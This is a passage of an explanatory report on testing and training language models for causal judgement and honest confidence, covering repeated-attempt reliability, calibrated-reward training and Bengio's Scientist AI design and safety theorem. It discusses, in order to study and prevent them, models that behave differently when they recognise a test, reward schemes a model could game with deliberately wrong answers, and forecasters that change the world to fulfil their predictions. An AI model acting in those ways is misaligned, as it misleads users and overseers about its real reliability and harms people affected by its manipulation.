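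*CausalVerify* (2026) requires the model to commit to a study design before it sees any data, so it can't choose the design that produces the most attractive result. In another condition, the researchers replace the model's design with a correct one and let it continue. If its answer then improves, the original design was at least part of the problem.

### Repeated attempts

A single attempt can make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts but will succeed in all five only 33% of the time. On the realistic exam's right-or-wrong tasks, Kimi K2.6 passed 91% at least once in three attempts but only 62% in all three. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 100% and 94%.

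Leban and colleagues also gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. GPT-6 Astra's success on right-or-wrong tasks hardly depended on the number of attempts. With five attempts, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B succeeded at least once nearly as often as Astra, but succeeded every time far less often. For single estimates, all three models' best attempts had very small errors, while their worst had errors at least ten times larger. Astra was least reliable on intervals.

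Attempts at the same task can differ widely. In one task, everyone at one end of the confounder's range had received the treatment and nobody at the other end had, so the data contained no direct comparison at either end and the answer depended on the choice of equation. The true effect was 0.42. In its three attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82, and its interval scores were 0.18, 5.0 and 9.9. A user who saw only one of these analyses would have had no warning that another attempt might give a very different answer.

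Repetition doesn't reveal every mistake, however. In the front-door problem with the effect of −0.121, all eight leading models gave intervals that missed the true value in all three attempts, and their estimates were nearly the same each time.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, therefore vary the question as well as repeating it. Their 544 questions are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, in which the details differ but the task is the same. Each model answers every question six times. If it is right $c$ times, the chance that four randomly chosen answers are all right is

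$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

so one mistake in six attempts lowers the question's score from 1 to 1/3. A family's score is the product of its four question scores, which estimates the chance of getting all 16 answers right.

| | Right on a single try | Same question right 4 times | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
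| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to get all 16 answers right. Some drop is expected, because 16 independent answers that each had a 97.8% chance of being right would all be right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors are concentrated in a few questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Asking it the same question again would therefore reveal few of its mistakes. Changing the question reveals more, since in most families that a leading model failed, it only ever missed one question.

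These percentages don't measure reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The exam also provides little direct evidence about causal judgement, because only two of its 136 families are about cause and effect, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images. But its method would suit a causal test. A tester could change the names, numbers and sentence order in the irrigation story and check whether the model still answers that the effect is not identifiable.

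When Anthropic's models failed a question on the exam, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so we can't tell whether the models were more likely to express doubt when they were wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

In its written reasoning about the irrigation story, Kimi K2.6 correctly concluded that the subsidy shows only the effect on farms that respond to it. It still gave the wrong answer, because it guessed that the question came from "a course or dataset where they expect" that answer.

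Here the guess lowered the model's score, but recognising a test could also raise it. A model that learned that examiners give credit for abstaining might abstain in exams and still give confident numbers to ordinary users. Its score would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Generating new stories does not solve this problem, because the format itself looks like an exam. Users rarely provide a list of permitted answers, and including "not identifiable" in the list suggests that it may be the right one.

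To measure how much this matters, one could give a model the same problems in two forms. The first would be the exam as it is. The second would look like an ordinary request from a colleague who sends a data file, describes the farms and asks how much erosion irrigation causes, without mentioning that the data might not be enough to answer the question. A model that abstained on the first form but gave a number on the second would pass the exam but would not be a trustworthy analyst.

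## Can honest uncertainty and causal understanding be trained or designed in?

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing and gives no credit for stating confidence truthfully. A simple remedy is to make the reward also depend on the model's stated confidence.

### Rewarding truthful confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have a model answer a question, analyse its uncertainty and then state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

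$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. For an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the model scores highest on average by stating its true chance of being right. The average score is then $p^2$, which is larger for more likely answers, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model says 60%, but only 0.27 if it says 90%.

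Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer with a truthful "60%" would lose 0.24 on average. If the log score replaced the Brier penalty, this strategy would work again even with the correctness term, because the log score's penalty has no upper limit. A deliberately wrong answer would then score higher than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

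Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to work with incomplete evidence. In a second experiment they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each version on the kind of task it had trained on and on five or six other sets of questions:

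| Training task | Reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | Brier score, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
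| Mathematics | None (pretrained model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.28 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness got 37% of its answers wrong and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain every time. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and hardly changed the accuracy.

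The improvement only partly carried over to other tasks. A model that always reported 50% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of questions. The HotpotQA model scored slightly better than this on other tasks, and the mathematics model scored worse. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the confidences in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 elsewhere.

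The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty did. Telling the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The training also seems to have done more than teach the model to report a signal it already had. A linear probe on the last layer of the model trained only for correctness barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.55), while the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term distinguished them moderately well (0.69). But a signal might have been easier to read in an earlier layer, and a second full-sized network trained to judge the answers reached 0.66.

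A pitfall of this method is that the model learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true. On HotpotQA, the grader accepted only exact matches, so a well-trained model should be less confident in a correct answer if its wording might differ from the reference answer. If the graders were people, the model would learn to predict their approval.

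Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. The small reasoning models that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested in 2026 rarely stated a low confidence, which would give the algorithm few chances to reward them for doing so. Damani and colleagues tried to give their mathematics model a better start by first training it on 500 written analyses of uncertainty. On other tasks, this reduced its calibration error from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy dropped to 43.8%, below that of the pretrained model.

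### Training on generated causal problems

Causal problems seem well suited to training with rewards. A program that generates an SCM can compute the right answer to each question about it, including whether an effect is identifiable, so it can produce any number of problems with known answers without human experts. It is much less clear whether models trained on such problems can solve new kinds of problem.

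The evidence from earlier sections is mostly discouraging. A model trained on Corr2Cause did much worse when testers merely renamed the variables, and small models trained on CLadder could succeed by learning patterns in its questions. These models learned from example answers, and reinforcement learning might work better. The experiments also did not test the models on types of causal graph missing from the training data. The taxi network trained on random walks is more encouraging because it handled detours well, but those detours were on the map it had learned.

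A convincing test would leave one type of problem, such as front-door problems, out of the training data and then check whether the model can solve it. The test should also include problems for which a learned shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, a developer could add to the irrigation story that irrigation causes the same amount of erosion on every farm. The average effect would then be identifiable, but a model that had only learned to abstain whenever it saw an instrument would still abstain.

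### The Scientist AI proposal

Both kinds of training need questions with known answers, which most questions about people, politics or the future don't have. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop a different approach called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety, but reports no experiments.

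The system would first process its training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". For instance, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. An ordinary language model learns to predict that sentence. The Scientist AI would instead be trained on the true statement that the society's website said this in 2025. Only measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would appear as plain facts. After training, a user could phrase a claim as a plain fact and get the probability that it is true, rather than what a person would be likely to say about it.

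Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and specify what it must achieve, but they give no algorithm for it. Sorting the text would require some difficult decisions, since a published measurement may be wrong or fraudulent. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a small percentage of errors would probably make little difference.

A neural network called the Predictor would then learn to estimate $P_n(y \mid x)$, the probability of a statement $y$ given a statement $x$ and the $n$ items of training data. This probability is a Bayesian posterior. Its prior gives every possible causal model of the world some probability and favours simple ones, and the data then shift weight towards the models that best explain them.

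As an example of our own, suppose three websites state X. We thought X was 50% likely before reading them, and a website is twice as likely to state X if X is true than if it is false. If the websites were written independently, the odds become $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ to 1, or 89%. If two copied from the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. Frequent repetition therefore doesn't necessarily make a claim much more probable, and the Predictor has to consider why people wrote it.

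A second component, the Explainer, would propose explanations, such as "two of the websites copied from the first". Whenever a text asserts X, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the statements to consider. The Predictor would estimate how likely each explanation is and use those probabilities to weight its average estimate for X. If it estimated that copying was 50% likely given everything it had read, it would put X at $0.5 \times 89\% + 0.5 \times 67\% = 78\%$.

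In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the Explainer, the component that proposes explanations, does not have to be neutral, because the Predictor evaluates its proposals. This seems too optimistic. A perfect Predictor would account for copying even if the Explainer never proposed it, but a real one might leave it out and answer 89%.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest because its answers would depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of its computing power, not on what the answers might achieve, though they could still be wrong. They also want it to avoid unjustified confidence, such as assigning a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior, which is the main difficulty.

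Finally, a guardrail would withhold risky answers. Before releasing an answer $q$, the system would ask the Predictor how much the release would increase the chance of a harmful event $H$. With $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the increase is

$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid do(\text{release } q)) - \text{logit}\,Q(H \mid do(\text{withhold}))$$

where $Q$ stands for the Predictor's estimates. If withholding the answer leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm and releasing it makes the chance 3 in 10,000, then $\Delta$ is about $\ln 3 = 1.1$. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold chosen by its designers. This is a question about an intervention, so the guardrail requires causal understanding as well as honest uncertainty.

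### Why training would ignore the effects of answers

If developers reward a system after deployment for accurate forecasts, it can earn a higher reward by changing the world to make its forecasts more accurate. It could predict a run on a bank and cause one by publishing the prediction. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of a system that makes the world easier to predict by getting people to kill one another.

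The Scientist AI would therefore train only on a fixed set of past data. Training could not reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. It also means developers could not choose between versions by how well their forecasts turn out after release. Later events could be added to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations to explain.

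The Predictor would still learn to predict the effects of its own answers. Suppose that publishing a forecast $q$ for a candidate's chance of winning makes the true chance $0.2 + 0.6q$. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 50%, because $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. Sometimes several different forecasts would each be correct if published. Separate software would then choose one by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest risk of harm.

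The mathematical definition of consequence invariance uses a hypothetical swap of future outcomes that the prior treats alike, such as heads and tails in a coin toss. If training favored one version of the Predictor because its answers made heads more likely, the swap would reverse that preference, so consequence-invariant training has to treat both versions the same way. Bengio and colleagues admit that this property is difficult to test by observing a system from the outside.

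The requirement excludes training on the consequences of answers, such as whether users were pleased with them. It doesn't obviously exclude the method of Damani and colleagues, even though that method uses reinforcement learning. Their reward compares each answer with a fixed answer key, so the model can't increase its reward by changing the world.

### What the safety theorem proves

The theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, with its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event $H$ by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. At every step of training,

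$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To define $R$, we sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. In each band, we find the share that would be dangerous if we drew networks at random, as at the start of training. $R$ is the largest of these shares, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training increases the share in any band. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$ within each band, so it is also at most $C \times R$ on average across the bands. For example, if $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

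The argument therefore depends on $C$ and $R$ being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can do severe damage only if its guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make them all. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar argument about Go, where a random player has almost no chance of finding 100 good moves in a row.

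But a network's errors are not independent. A Predictor that underestimates the danger of flattery could misjudge all 10,000 flattering messages for the same reason. If one Predictor in 100 had this flaw, $R$ would be at least about 0.01. The theorem does not assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with ways that networks commonly vary. This is probably the weakest point in the safety argument, and it is hard to check. A randomly drawn network almost never predicts well, so researchers cannot sample random networks to estimate what share of accurate Predictors are dangerous.

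Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small $C$. If nothing in training rewards harmful effects, dangerous Predictors should become more common only by accident. This is plausible, but accidental side effects of training are not always small.

The theorem does not establish that $C$ and $R$ are small for accurate Predictors, so it does not prove that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, as LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), claims. The announcement does add that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

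Even a small bound would leave several dangers. The theorem measures harm by the posterior rather than the truth, so if nothing in the data suggests that a chemical is toxic, a Predictor that recommends it does not count as dangerous. The argument also does not cover isolated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people. Many releases could each be acceptable but cause harm together. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05, and these increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that the guardrail would be adequate over a whole deployment if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly.

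### Objections to the design

One objection is that "X is true" might not mean what the Predictor's designers intend. Most of its confirmed facts would come from mathematics, computing and science, but users would also ask about psychology and politics. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that what the Predictor had learned might fail completely on those subjects. Bengio replied that it would then give probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is the right response to a lack of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a true fact usually explains many different texts at once, so interpreting the factual form correctly should help the Predictor explain its data.

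The first reply assumes that the Predictor can detect when a question is outside its competence. The models trained by Damani and colleagues remained overconfident on unfamiliar tasks even though their training rewarded calibration. The Scientist AI would be trained differently, so this is only weak evidence against it. Bengio takes the problem seriously. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named the risk that the meanings of these statements would drift, and suggested testing for it.

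The Predictor might also know things that it can't express in words. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". Explanations in ordinary language should help because people can inspect them, but Bengio and colleagues say that this solves the problem only partly. They argue that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it produces the coordinated errors that the theorem covers, so their argument depends on the same two unmeasured quantities.

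Critics also argue that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what. The causal hierarchy theorem supports them if the system has only passive observations and makes no further assumptions. But the Predictor's data would also include reports of experiments, and its prior would supply assumptions, including that causes do not come after their effects. If two theories explained the data equally well, it would average over them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a separate agent could use the Predictor to choose informative experiments, while the guardrail ruled out harmful ones.

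Averaging over models is honest, but it can hide how much an answer depends on the prior. The two models of a treatment described earlier predict the same result for every trial, but in model A the treatment does nothing, and in model B it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. If both are equally probable, the Predictor should put the chance that an untreated survivor would have survived treatment at 50%. But its prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If model A's description were three bits shorter, A would be $2^3 = 8$ times as probable, and the answer would be 89%. No further trial of this treatment could change that number. A user might take it for a finding about patients when it only reflects a preference for simple theories. To avoid misleading the user, the system would have to report that the data do not settle the question.

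Another objection is that an honest predictor could easily become part of a dangerous agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out the answer. It might also answer a question about how to cure cancer with a plan that involves building an unsafe agent. The designers reply that the guardrail would check each answer for harm. In the interview, Bengio also proposed building a safe agent from the Predictor itself. A single network would choose the actions and estimate their harm, and its training would keep it from exploiting uncertainty in the harm estimates. But the July paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, so its theorem does not support this proposal.

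Critics also worry that AI is advancing so fast that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an introduction to the interview. In response, Bengio proposes starting with a guardrail for existing agents, which could be a smaller, more specialised model. A full-scale agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, and Bengio said that LawZero could not afford this without support from companies, governments or large donors.

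### Proposed experiments and early results

LawZero plans two kinds of experiment, which Bengio described to 80,000 Hours. In the first, researchers would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, they would fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective and measure whether deception decreases as training continues. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the safety theorem would not apply because the model would not have started from random weights.

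Bengio and colleagues propose more specific tests of their assumptions. To check whether the Predictor distinguishes claims from facts, testers could ask about pairs of statements that differ only in saying "X" or "someone claimed X". They could also translate or reword a question and see whether the probability changes. To test the safety argument, they could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

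In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the system was under way and that they would evaluate each component at increasing scales. Bengio said in the interview that, in early work, most open models did worse on standard benchmarks after the team fine-tuned them on almost anything. He attributed this to developers fitting the models too closely to the benchmarks. The fine-tuning may also have erased some of what the models had learned, as probably happened to the mathematics model that Damani and colleagues first trained on written analyses. In either case, if a score falls after training with the Scientist AI objective, researchers will need a control model, fine-tuned for equally long on ordinary text, to tell whether the new objective caused the drop.
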